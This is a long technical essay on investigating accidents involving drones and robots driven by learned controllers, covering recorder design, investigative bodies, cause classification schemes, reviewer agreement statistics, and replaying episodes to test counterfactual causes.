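The debriefing also revealed that a row of zeros could mean a fault in the recorder instead of the robot. Winfield and colleagues therefore suggest a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The drone's recorder could store a heartbeat from each computer, which would help an investigator distinguish a stalled camera computer from a lost connection.

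The investigators regretted interviewing the witnesses before examining the log, because the data would have suggested better questions. But a witness who learns from such a question that the power failed may start to remember noticing it. It would be safer to let witnesses tell their story first, then study the log and return with specific questions.

These tests were small and not entirely independent. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed the framework, although he did not know the plot in advance. Pepper followed a predefined program and the exoskeleton lost power, so neither case tested whether investigators can explain a neural network's decision.

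### Who should investigate

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft, and the operator's home country, may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers can therefore help interpret the data, but a public body directs the work and writes the report.

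Ladkin adds that investigators must report hazards that did not contribute to the accident. If investigators noticed a worn battery cable on the drone, they would have to recommend a remedy even though the battery had worked properly.

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and keeps investigations separate from any proceedings over blame. It also restricts the release of voice recordings and witness statements so that people can speak openly. A country's designated authority can still allow disclosure if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. Ladkin notes that victims, relatives and lawyers consider establishing who was responsible just as important as prevention, but they have to pursue it through a separate process.

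An older version of Annex 13, reproduced in *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, counted an event as an accident only if it happened after someone had boarded the aircraft intending to fly. That would have excluded every drone without passengers. ICAO, the UN agency responsible for the annex, has since extended the definition to unmanned aircraft, but a national authority would be unlikely to investigate a small drone that hit a tree and hurt nobody, so the company would probably investigate the accident itself.

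Other robots have no equivalent of Annex 13. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues pointed out that Britain had no agency for investigating robot accidents like the one it has for air accidents, and that the regulators for care homes and workplaces probably lacked the expertise to do it. They proposed that such regulators set up robot accident branches and record near misses as well as accidents. Until then, they wrote, people would often have to contact the manufacturer, so every robot should carry its maker's contact details.

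They also proposed a team of five: an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on human-robot interaction, another on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have useful knowledge but also a stake in the findings. In Rose's case, the retirement complex required the cleaner to disinfect the robot, which probably damaged its sensors, and a manager from that complex would sit on the team. It would be safer to treat the manager and the engineer as advisers, as aviation does, and leave the conclusions to the independent members. For a learned controller, the team would also need someone who can investigate training data and neural networks.

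### When only the manufacturer can read the data

Independent investigators may depend on the company whose product they are investigating. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of fatal automated-car crashes needed the manufacturers' help to extract data from proprietary recorders. A manufacturer could delay releasing the data, hand over only part of it or interpret it in its own favour.

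One response is an open standard for recorders, such as the draft standard for the ethical black box, which anyone could read and use for free. That would help investigators open the files, but not necessarily understand them. The exoskeleton's log was an ordinary table, yet the two investigators found it hard to interpret and wished they had an exoskeleton expert on the team.

Another way to secure evidence is to require companies to keep certain evidence and share it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend this for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks such as making purchases online. Developers and the companies that deploy the agents would keep activity logs and system documentation, and would give investigators access to these records and the system on request. Ezell and colleagues argue that public incident databases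 are a poor substitute because companies usually leave out sensitive information.

For a drone, access to the system would mean being able to run the network. This may be more useful than any document, because nobody can tell from the weights why the drone turned. To protect its trade secrets, the manufacturer could keep the weights on its own computer while an independent investigator supplied the recorded images and compared the new outputs with the recorded ones. A hash of the drone's weights, lodged with a third party on the day of the accident, would help to show that the manufacturer had used the same weights in the test.

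Some robots may also be able to produce detailed accounts of their own behaviour. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, considers what this would mean for accident investigations. Such an account might be all that a family could obtain without the manufacturer's help. But it comes from the machine under investigation, and a fluent explanation can be wrong, so investigators would still need the log to check it.

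These arrangements are easier to enforce when an investigator has legal powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and some car crashes, can subpoena evidence. A family or a small care home would usually have to go to court, and by then the recorder may have overwritten the data.

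## Classifying episodes by cause

A timeline and a causal graph explain one episode. To decide what to repair first, a company has to compare many episodes, so investigators label each one and count the labels. A symptom label such as "dropped object" describes what a bystander would see, while a cause label such as "misjudged depth" describes what went wrong earlier and gives an engineer something to change.

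The two kinds of label can lead to different priorities. Suppose a company operates a fleet of cup-moving robot arms and investigates 75 failures (all the numbers are invented):

| Cause | Dropped the cup | Knocked it over | Missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged depth | 6 | 14 | 10 | 30 |
| Worn gripper pads | 22 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Late command | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 22 | 18 | 75 |

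Misjudged depth causes more failures than worn gripper pads do, but it is easy to overlook because its failures are spread across three symptoms and it causes fewer drops than either of the other two causes. Dropping is the most common symptom, and an engineer who tried to reduce it would mostly end up replacing pads.

Symptom labels are still useful because a reviewer can assign one from video in seconds, and they show how much harm is at stake. Cause labels take longer, need more of the recorded data, and often stay provisional until someone has rerun the episode with the suspected cause removed. It seems best to keep the two in separate columns and never add their counts together.

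### Eight kinds of cause

A working scheme for learned controllers needs at least these categories:

| Category | Where the cause lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Data that reached the controller late, damaged or not at all | Glare hides the branch from the drone's camera |
| Perception | A wrong reading of adequate data | The branch is clear in the image, but the network does not register it |
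| Instruction or goal | An ambiguous or misread instruction | A robot told to put a sponge in a pot starts washing a dish |
| Action generation | An unsuitable command despite a correct reading of the scene and goal | The network registers the branch but turns too gently |
| Execution and hardware | A sound command that the machine did not carry out | A safety filter caps the turn, or a motor fails |
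| Environment outside the design range | Conditions beyond those the designers approved | Gusts exceed the drone's wind limit |
| Human or remote operator | Something a person did or failed to do during operation or maintenance | An operator takes over and steers into the tree |
| Organisation | Rules, staffing, training, checks and release procedures | Nobody tests new weights on bare winter trees |

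The choice between the sensing and perception labels depends on whether the controller's input contained enough information. If an engineer can see the branch in the exact image the network received, the label is perception. A branch one pixel wide is harder to classify, because a person might miss it too. The engineer could then check whether another network, or a person comparing consecutive images, can find it. If neither can, the label is sensing, and the remedy is a better camera or a slower flight. Misjudged depth is a sensing fault if a depth camera returned the wrong distance, and a perception fault if the network inferred the wrong distance from a good image.

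Perception and action generation failures are the hardest to tell apart. If separate programs detect obstacles and plan the path, the log shows which one was wrong. But the hypothetical drone's network doesn't output whether it detected the branch. If the drone had turned slightly away from the branch in response to earlier images, that would suggest the network had detected it. Without such evidence, reviewers can only guess whether perception or action generation failed, so the scheme should include a combined label for these cases.

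A robot that lifts the red block when told to lift the blue one may have misinterpreted the word or misidentified the colour. Abbas and Seraj's rewording test settled a similar question for the robot that let go of the cube too early, so that failure is classified under instruction. If a customer types the wrong address and the drone flies there, the controller has interpreted its goal correctly, so the failure is labelled human.

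Action-generation failures are easier to distinguish from execution failures if the recorder stored both the proposed and the executed command. Cowling's robot arm often failed to start, but it was following the network's commands, so these failures are classified as action generation.

The environment category requires a written limit on operating conditions, because without one it becomes a catch-all for failures that nobody can explain. Suppose the designers approved a drone for gusts of up to 10 metres per second. If the gust reached 8, the drone should have coped, and the cause lies elsewhere. If the gust reached 14, the label fits, but the investigator should also ask why the drone was flying.

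Human and organisational causes often occur together. The cup-moving arm, for example, ran with an uncalibrated camera because a technician made a mistake and there was no start-up check to catch it. Someone who records only the technician's mistake will probably recommend more care, which is likely to prevent fewer failures than a check that stops the arm from starting when its camera is uncalibrated.

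The five explanations for the invented drone accident don't match these categories one to one. For example, "changed setting" could mean a wrong camera exposure, which is a sensing fault, or wrongly scaled turning commands, which are an execution fault. In both cases somebody changed the setting, and the company's procedures let the drone take off with it.

### What aviation's HFACS adds

Aviation investigators have a widely used scheme for the human side of accidents, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps. They built on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who argued that accidents combine mistakes at the controls with weaknesses that have lain dormant in the organisation. The scheme has four levels:

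| HFACS level | What it covers | Possible example in the invented accident |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception, and deliberate violations of rules | The remote operator takes over too late |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The operator's condition, teamwork and surroundings | She is watching 20 drones at once |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning, and known problems left uncorrected | A manager schedules the flight despite a forecast of strong gusts |
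| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | The company rewards punctual delivery but not cancelled flights |

An HFACS investigator can assign labels at every level, so one accident may count as both a decision error and a failure of supervision. This is probably the most useful feature for a robot company to copy. The robot studies discussed below classify what the controller or the robot did and have no category for management. Those categories suit a laboratory comparing controllers, but a company that used them could not attribute an episode to a fault in its own procedures.

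The lowest level of HFACS fits neural networks poorly. A violation requires someone who knows a rule and breaks it, which does not describe a network that flies close to trees because its training rewarded speed. An investigator who treats the network as the pilot might call a missed branch a perceptual error, but would still have this problem with violations. HFACS also has no detailed categories for late images or damaged weights, because its subject is people. A company could use HFACS for operators, technicians, developers and managers, and the first five categories of the working scheme for the machine.

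### The earliest causal error

Many robotics researchers give each failure a single label, usually the earliest error that led to it. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) followed this rule in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, where they tested four learned controllers on a two-armed robot with tasks that included unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They replayed synchronised logs alongside video from several cameras. If the gripper missed its grip and the arm then drifted off course, they labelled the failure a grasp error.

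The earliest-error rule prevents reviewers from counting consequences as causes. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, use the label "state mismatch" for a robot that acts on a false belief about its progress, such as an arm that misses an object and then carries on as if holding it. Both errors are real, but there would have been no false belief if the grasp had succeeded. A reviewer applying the rule would therefore label this failure a grasp error.

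The rule fails when causes act jointly. Suppose the invented drone's two clocks agree and the gust exceeded the approved wind limit. The network should have started the turn 1.56 seconds before the impact, but its images were 100 milliseconds late. The gust came 1.50 seconds before the impact, after the late images, so the label is sensing. If the gust had come slightly earlier, at 1.60 seconds before the impact, the label for almost the same accident would be environment.

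In both versions, the drone would have missed the branch if only one of the two causes had been present. Suppose the company has 40 such accidents, all with late images just before the gust. Its statistics will list 40 sensing failures and no environmental ones. Enforcing the wind limit would have prevented all 40 accidents, but a manager reading those statistics might conclude that it would have prevented none.

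The earliest error may also be harmless. In Yu and Qiu's tests, the best controller recovered from 8 of the 26 errors they counted as chances to recover. A reviewer who labels the first visible mistake will therefore sometimes choose one the robot later corrected. *Embodied Turing Machines* avoids this by choosing the first error from which the robot never recovered.

A third problem is deciding how far back to look. A reviewer can't find the pause in Cowling's training recordings by searching only the episode's log, because the recordings were made before the network existed, but searching back without limit will nearly always lead to a management decision. A reasonable compromise is to count each episode by the earliest error within it, and to list separately every other factor that passes the counterfactual test, whenever it arose. The company can then count how many accidents each correction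 would have prevented, though the totals will add up to more than the number of accidents.

### What the counts contain

Published failure statistics can be misleading even when every label is reasonable, for example when the unit of counting is unclear. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) analysed the kinds of mistake a VLA made. It describes a random sample of 150 failed episodes, cut into 424 video segments, one for each attempt. A vision-language model drafted the labels, and people reviewed and corrected them.

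To avoid counting repeated attempts, Zheng and colleagues defined the root cause of an episode as its earliest meaningful failure. Their table of root causes, however, gives results for "424 failed episodes", and its rows add up to 424. The table therefore seems to count attempts after all. These are its results, with the smallest groups merged:

| Label | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp failed | 267 | 63% |
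| Robot attempted nothing | 96 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 22 | 5% |
| Poor alignment when reaching or placing | 20 | 5% |
| Object released too early | 16 | 4% |
| Stack toppled, or object lost on the way | 3 | 1% |

The difference could be large, because the average episode contained 2.8 attempts. A robot that misses an object can try again, and an episode with five missed grasps would count five times. The share of episodes that began with a failed grasp might be well below 63 percent. The labels also mostly describe symptoms, since a failed grasp or an idle robot could have any of several causes.

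A second difficulty is overlapping labels. Yu and Qiu tested four controllers on the SO-101, a cheap robot arm. Each controller made 20 attempts at each of four tasks, such as packing snacks into a box. Of the 320 attempts, 181 failed. Yu and Qiu state that each failure received one primary label, but their table contains 489 labels, an average of 2.7 per failure:

| Controller | Failures | Unstable grasp | Repeated movements | State mismatch | Poor precision |
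|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 8 |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 50 | 51 | 38 | 4 |
| Wall-X | 39 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 35 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

Yu and Qiu then divide the failures into semantic failures, in which the controller misunderstands the scene or the task, and execution failures. They measure semantic failures by the rate of state mismatch, and execution failures by the average of the rates of unstable grasps and repeated movements, leaving out poor precision. By these measures, execution failures occur in 91 to 100 percent of failed attempts, depending on the controller, and semantic failures in 46 to 98 percent. They conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure.

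The labels don't support so strong a conclusion. All 59 failures in the packing task carry the same three labels, so the counts can't show which problem came first. Under the working scheme, an unstable grasp might also be a perception fault if the controller had misjudged the object's position. The comparison between controllers is more convincing. State mismatch appears in 98 percent of ACT's failures but only 46 percent of π0.5's, on the same arm and with the same definitions, so π0.5 does seem better at keeping track of the task.

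A list can also mix symptoms and causes. Zhang and colleagues labelled 180 failures. They classed 75 percent as problems with the robot's behaviour, including grasp errors (32 percent) and badly timed releases (18 percent), and 25 percent as problems in the model, including faulty perception (9 percent). They concluded that most failures come from small errors of position or timing rather than from misunderstanding the task.

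However, Zhang and colleagues write that grasp errors arise mainly from mislocating objects and from noisy depth readings. If all the grasp errors had such causes, sensing and perception problems would account for 41 percent of the failures instead of 9. The two categories describe different points in the same chain of events, so comparing their sizes means little. The researchers warn that symptoms occur together and that many scenes are hard to trace to a single root cause.

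The sample may also be unrepresentative. The study's success rates imply about 500 failures just in the tests with familiar objects and positions, so the 180 failures in the sample appear to be a selection. If it included more failures from one task than from another, the share of each cause would shift accordingly.

### Rules that assign the label

Software can assign labels from a log without human judgement. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test in which vision-language models steered a simulated human body through houses. The task was to find an object such as a sofa, walk up to it and, in about half the episodes, sit on it. Every half-second, the model chose a movement such as walking or turning. The simulator kept the body balanced as it carried out each movement, so poor balance could not cause a failure.

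For each stage of the task, the researchers wrote an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matched determined the label. For example, if the target took up at least 100 pixels of the image at some point but the model's output never mentioned it, the label was "target in view but not seen".

Nine models found their target in 5,473 episodes but failed to reach it and stop in 3,706 of them. The rules divided these failures as follows:

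| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The body arrived, or got stuck against an obstacle, but the model kept going | 34% |
| The model declared that it had arrived while still more than 20 cm away | 30% |
| The model turned away and lost the target, or found it too late | 17% |
| The body kept turning or moving without getting closer | 10% |
| The model claimed to see a target that had left the image | 9% |

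In another 726 episodes, the model stopped beside a seat it was supposed to use, but in 513 of them it failed to sit properly. In 58 percent of these failures, the body sat down where there was no seat.

Rules like these can process thousands of episodes, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same logs will get the same labels. But the rules work best in a simulator, where the software has exact values for every distance and contact. The invented drone's log, by contrast, doesn't contain the true distance to the branch.

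The order of the rules also matters, because the label comes from the first matching rule in the list, not the first problem to occur. If the body spent most of an episode stuck behind a table and the target then appeared briefly but was missing from the model's output, the label would still be "target in view but not seen". The drone company could avoid this by applying every rule that matches. A flight with late images and a capped turn would then get both labels, and the timeline would show which came first.

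A category's name can imply more about the cause than its rule establishes. Siyao and colleagues attribute the largest group in the table to a lack of body awareness, but the rule establishes only that the body had arrived or was stuck and the model did not react. The models received camera images and text, but no touch data or direct information about the body's position. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be this missing input rather than a missing ability. If so, the working scheme would classify many of these failures under sensing instead of perception, and the remedy would be a contact sensor.

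### Do two reviewers agree?

When people assign the labels, a company should check whether two reviewers working separately choose the same ones. Suppose they agree on 75 of 100 episodes, some of them by chance. If each reviewer labels 40 percent of episodes as perception, 30 percent as action generation, 20 percent as execution and 10 percent as sensing, labels assigned at random in those proportions would match in 30 percent of cases (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30).

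Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. With only 100 episodes, though, the uncertainty interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.76.

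Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In the table from Zheng and colleagues, 63 percent of the labels are "grasp failed". Two reviewers who assigned labels at random in the table's proportions would agree 45 percent of the time, so 75 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.54.

The 25 disagreements are often more informative than kappa. If 15 of them are about whether the cause was perception or action generation, the reviewers probably need a clearer definition, or the logs lack the data to tell the two apart. If the disagreements follow no pattern, the reviewers may need more training or more time.

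Reviewers can agree on a label that is wrong. Two reviewers who watch the same video of a missed grasp may both blame the network because neither can see that the robot's processor was overloaded. A better test than agreement is to include some episodes whose cause is known, such as ones where an engineer deliberately delayed the camera images, and count how often the reviewers identify it.

### What vision-language models get wrong

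Software can also generate the categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method in which a vision-language model looks at images from before and after each failure and writes an explanation. A language model then groups the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list. It assigns each failure to the categories that fit and flags those that fit none, which could be rare or new kinds of failure.

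The method can reveal problems that nobody thought to list. On RoboFail, a collection of failed kitchen tasks, it produced sensible groups such as perception errors and errors in choosing a tool or container. But another group contained failed grasps and unintended drops, which are symptoms rather than causes. Automatic grouping separates the two only if the explanations it groups already do so.

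Everything therefore depends on the explanations. RoboFail includes explanations by experts for 100 simulated and 30 real failures, and Gupta and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each new explanation meant the same thing:

| Model | Matches on simulated failures | Matches on real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 57% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% | 33% |
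| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 20% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10% | 10% |

The best model matched the experts on only 57 percent of the 30 real failures. With so few failures, its true rate could be anywhere between about 39 and 73 percent. Newer models may well do better, but the models in this test received images centred on the known time of the failure, a description of the task and the list of actions the robot had carried out. A company searching raw logs would first have to find when the failure happened.

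A wrong explanation can be worded much like a right one. For example, "The robot dropped the cup because its grip was loose" and "The robot dropped the cup because it released too early" share most of their words but would lead to different repairs. Gupta and colleagues also used an automatic measure of text similarity to compare the models' explanations with the experts'. On the real failures, Cosmos-Reason1-7B had the highest similarity, although only 13 percent of its explanations matched the experts' in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest similarity and the most matches.

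Models can also miss the decisive moment. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received one image per second, its matches fell to 66 percent on simulated failures and 42 percent on real ones. It did better when the software selected images in which the scene had visibly changed. At one image per second, the hypothetical drone would fly 12 metres between images, so the branch might not appear in any of them.

Training a model specifically to explain robot failures does not necessarily help. Gupta and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained for this task. On the real RoboFail cases, which were new to both models, they matched the experts 47 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same judge. The specialised models sometimes described events that had not happened.

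The results from *HumanCLAW* suggest another weakness, this time in newer models. They often misjudged whether the body they were steering had reached its target or was touching something, although they usually recognised a target that was in view. Gemini 3.1, for example, had its target in view in 70 percent of episodes and acknowledged it in 65 percent. This evidence is indirect, because the models were not reviewing a recording. But an investigator needs the same kind of judgement to determine whether a gripper touched a cup or stopped a centimetre short.

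A video can't show that the drone was running the wrong weights or that its processor was overloaded. A model given only the video will tend to attribute the failure to something visible, such as the wind or the branch. Investigators should therefore check hashes, timestamps and commands with ordinary software first, then give the results to the model along with the video.

Having people correct a model's drafts, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a sensible way to save time, but a reviewer who has just read a plausible explanation may accept it too readily. To measure this, the company could ask reviewers to label a random tenth of the episodes without seeing the drafts. If reviewers change 5 percent of the drafts they see, but their independent labels disagree with 30 percent of the hidden drafts, they are probably approving many drafts that they should have corrected.

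## Replaying an episode and changing one thing at a time

The causal graph of the invented drone accident left open whether the network would have turned the drone in time if its images had arrived without delay. To find out, an investigator has to replay the episode.

### Playback, re-inference and closed-loop replay

Playback shows recorded data again without running the controller. An investigator who watches the drone's video alongside its commands can learn what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened if something had been different. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a system that rebuilds recorded drives in a simulator, has a playback mode in which the car follows its original path frame by frame. This lets engineers compare the simulated images with real ones from the same viewpoints.

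Re-inference reruns the controller on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones. If the drone's network produces the recorded commands from the recorded images, the investigator almost certainly has the right weights. The investigator then changes one input to see how the command changes, as Abbas and Seraj did when they reworded the instruction in 21 recorded decisions.

Drone autopilots already offer a version of this for conventional software. With PX4's *System-wide Replay*, an engineer picks one program, feeds it the messages it received in flight, and blocks the other programs that normally supply them. Settings change when they did in flight unless the engineer overrides them. The autopilot must have logged every input at its full rate. The default log does this for the program that estimates position and attitude. The equivalent tool in ArduPilot's *Testing with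 Replay* writes the original and recomputed estimates to one file so an engineer can plot them together.

Closed-loop replay runs the controller in a simulator, where its commands change what it senses next. It is the only one of the three that can test whether a change would have prevented the collision, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

### When recorded data stop being valid

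AdvantageKit's *Replay Example*, from the makers of logging software for competition robots, describes a robot whose estimate of its position made an impossible jump across the field because its camera software had reported a target that wasn't there. Real targets were made of four-cornered strips of tape, so the engineers changed the code to reject any image whose corner count was not divisible by four. When they ran the new code on the recorded data, the jump disappeared. *Replay Example* concludes that the team now knew exactly what the new code would have done on the field.

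That is true only if the robot's movements did not depend on the position estimate. If they did, the corrected code would have driven the robot somewhere else, and the camera would have recorded different images.

The same problem would affect the invented drone within a few images. Suppose a changed network starts the turn 100 milliseconds earlier, at 90 degrees per second. By the time the original drone started turning, the changed one would have rotated 9 degrees. With a focal length of 320 pixels, that moves an object at the centre of the image about 51 pixels away (320 × tan 9°). The recorded image still shows the object in the centre, so the network would respond as if the drone had not yet begun to turn.

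Re-inference is therefore reliable for the first command that differs, and less so for each one after it.

### Why an unchanged replay may not match

Even with nothing changed on purpose, a replay can differ from the original episode for at least five reasons:

| Source of mismatch | What differs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The controller draws different random numbers | Supply the recorded numbers and compare the outputs |
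| GPU arithmetic | Another processor rounds its sums differently | Run the same inputs on the original computer and on the replacement |
| Thread timing | Programs finish in a different order, so the network receives another image | Compare the image number behind each command with the log |
| Missing state | The controller starts with a different memory, or lacks an input nobody logged | Replay from start-up, or from a saved copy of the memory |
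| Simulator physics | The same motor commands produce a different movement | Feed recorded commands to the simulated vehicle for half a second at a time and compare its movement |

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), an analysis of AI agents built on language models, separates randomness in sampling from differences in the arithmetic. Fixing the random seed removes only the randomness in sampling. The arithmetic differences might help explain why about a third of Abbas and Seraj's paired outcomes flipped even though the seeds were the same.

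The arithmetic differs because computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many inputs the computer processes together). Results varied even though the models always chose the most probable next word. The variation was substantial with a common 16-bit number format and almost vanished with 32-bit numbers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes adding numbers in the same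 order on every type of GPU.

Rounding errors would probably affect the drone's network less than a language model, because they change a turn rate only slightly but may make a language model choose a different word. A VLA that chooses its movements from a fixed list is at more risk than the drone's network, because a rounding error could make it choose a different movement. The investigator should also process the images one at a time, as the drone did, because processing 30 together to save time could change the outputs.

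Thread timing can produce larger differences. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on which one program detects objects and another plans a movement every 20 milliseconds from the latest detections. In one run the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the second image instead of the third. If the older image leads to a fault, repeating the test may not reproduce it. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) traces such variation to the design of ROS 2, which starts whichever task is ready first.

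Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, replayed one recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors, using software that estimates a car's path from laser scans. On one processor every run gave the same result. On two others the accuracy varied considerably, and on the slowest the software lost track of the car. When they forced the software's tasks to run in a fixed order, the results were identical across all runs and processors.

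A repeatable replay may still differ from the original episode. If the investigator replays the invented flight in a fixed order without delays, every image will reach the network on time and the accident may not recur. Sagmeister and colleagues' software can hold back each message for a chosen time, so the investigator should enter the delays from the log.

Missing state is often the hardest mismatch to find because the log doesn't show that anything is missing. In the forum thread *EKF2 replay results don't match*, a PX4 user whose position estimates had gone badly wrong in flight tried to reproduce them from the log. The replay gave different estimates before the user had changed any settings. PX4's instructions for replaying EKF2, the program that produces these estimates, are to start logging when the autopilot boots. This helps because EKF2 builds each estimate on earlier ones. Gaps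 in the log also make a replay less accurate.

AdvantageKit's *Non-Deterministic Data Sources* lists other inputs that engineers forget to log, such as values from a driver's dashboard and files on the robot's own computer. It recommends replaying logs regularly during development to check that the outputs match. That seems wise for any robot company, because after an accident it is too late to start recording a missing input.

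A simulator can produce different results when the same test is repeated. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of driving simulators in which this happened often. In some set-ups, up to 74 percent of tests showed the more severe of the two kinds of inconsistency that the study measured.

### Reproducing the accident first

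An investigator should trust a replay with a change only if the unchanged replay reproduces the accident. If the simulated drone misses the branch the real drone hit even without a correction, missing it after a correction is no evidence that the correction worked.

An investigator needs to set a numerical limit in advance on how far a replay can differ from the real episode and still count as reproducing it. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) calls the acceptable variation between repeated runs the tolerance. For the invented drone, the tolerance has to be smaller than 30 centimetres, the distance by which the drone would have missed the branch without the gust. A replay that is off by 70 centimetres is too inaccurate to distinguish a hit from a miss. A reasonable requirement is that the simulated drone stays within 15 centimetres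 of its real path and hits the same branch.

Ordinary satellite positioning is not accurate enough to check this, so the investigator would have to reconstruct the path from the camera images and the broken branch.

Tuning the simulator to reproduce a crash also risks circular reasoning. If an investigator strengthens the simulated wind until the drone hits the tree, the matching replay is no longer evidence that the simulator is right. A better approach is to tune the simulator on earlier parts of the flight and then test it on the last few seconds.

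The replay must also start at a suitable moment. Valle and colleagues describe an automated search for the shortest stretch that still produces the failure. In their example, a small rover driven by a neural network leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded points. The software tries starting the simulation at the 9th point, then the 13th, then the 15th. The failure no longer occurs when the simulation starts at the 15th, so the software moves back to the 14th. The basic version of the method runs each candidate 30 times and uses statistical tests to check that the failure is as frequent as before and has similar characteristics.

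Valle and colleagues also tested the method on software that assigns lifts to passengers. In all six scenarios, the shortened version reproduced the failure more reliably than the full day of traffic, probably because random differences had less time to build up. But a replay that starts too late can leave out the cause, so the drone's replay should begin two or three seconds before the impact, ahead of the first late image.

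### RVPLAYER: separating the wind from the motors

A what-if replay of a drone accident needs the same wind as the real flight, but most drones have no wind sensor. Their accelerometers measure the combined effect of the wind and the motors. Changing a setting changes how the motors behave, so the recorded accelerations no longer apply. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) solves this by separating the effect of the wind from that of the motors.

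They begin with the known equations of motion for the type of vehicle and use data from normal operation to estimate the values that vary between individual vehicles. The resulting model runs on board alongside the real vehicle. In each cycle of the control loop, it predicts the vehicle's next position, speed and orientation from the current state and the motor commands. The real vehicle follows

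ṡ = F(s) + G(s)u + d

where s is its state, ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the set of motor commands. F(s) is the change that would occur without any commands, G(s)u is the effect of the commands, and d is the outside disturbance, such as wind. The software estimates d by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured change:

d̂ = ṡ − (F(s) + G(s)u)

Suppose the example drone accelerates sideways at 5 m/s², but the model predicts only 2 m/s² from the drone's motors and tilt. The software attributes the remaining 3 m/s² to wind. In a replay, the simulator adds that 3 m/s² at the same point in the episode, whatever the motors are doing.

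The model also reduces the amount of data to store. When it predicts the motion well, the investigator can recalculate the motion later, so the recorder can save disturbances less often. The logging rate is

f = fₘ × max(Eᵢ / Eᵢ,max)

where fₘ is the rate of the control loop, Eᵢ is the current prediction error for one part of the state, such as its roll angle, and Eᵢ,max is the largest error that is normal for that part. On a drone with 400 cycles per second, an error of a quarter of the normal maximum leads to 100 entries per second. If any error exceeds its maximum, the recorder saves every cycle. It also saves every change of a setting, and the sensor readings and basic state twice a second.

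In the main example, someone raises a delivery drone's velocity gain from 0.6 to 5.7. The gain determines how strongly the drone corrects errors in its horizontal speed, so it now corrects them 9.5 times as strongly. For several days the drone flies straight routes and gentle turns without trouble, while operators make other, legitimate changes to its settings. Then it makes a sharp turn in a gust strong enough to move tree branches, overcorrects and crashes.

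Choi and colleagues replayed the flight with different factors removed:

| Replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | Crash |
| Gain change undone | No crash |
| An unrelated setting change undone | Crash |
| Gust removed | No crash |

The gain and the gust were both necessary, but only the gain can be corrected, so it is the root cause. MAYDAY, an earlier tool that traces an accident to a region of the control code, pointed to the wrong part of the controller.

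Testing every combination of setting changes takes too long when there are many, since just ten give 1,024 combinations. Choi and colleagues' software instead searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident and still lets the vehicle complete its mission. Without the second condition, shutting the vehicle down would count as a solution. In all 12 cases with altered settings, the search found the right one or two settings, using 112 to 178 replays and taking between about half an hour and two and a half hours.

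In the gust example, the recorder used 0.17 GB of storage a day instead of 4.04 GB. On average, it needed 6.57 percent of the space used by a simple design that logs everything. The savings would matter less for the invented drone, because a model of its motion can't regenerate its video.

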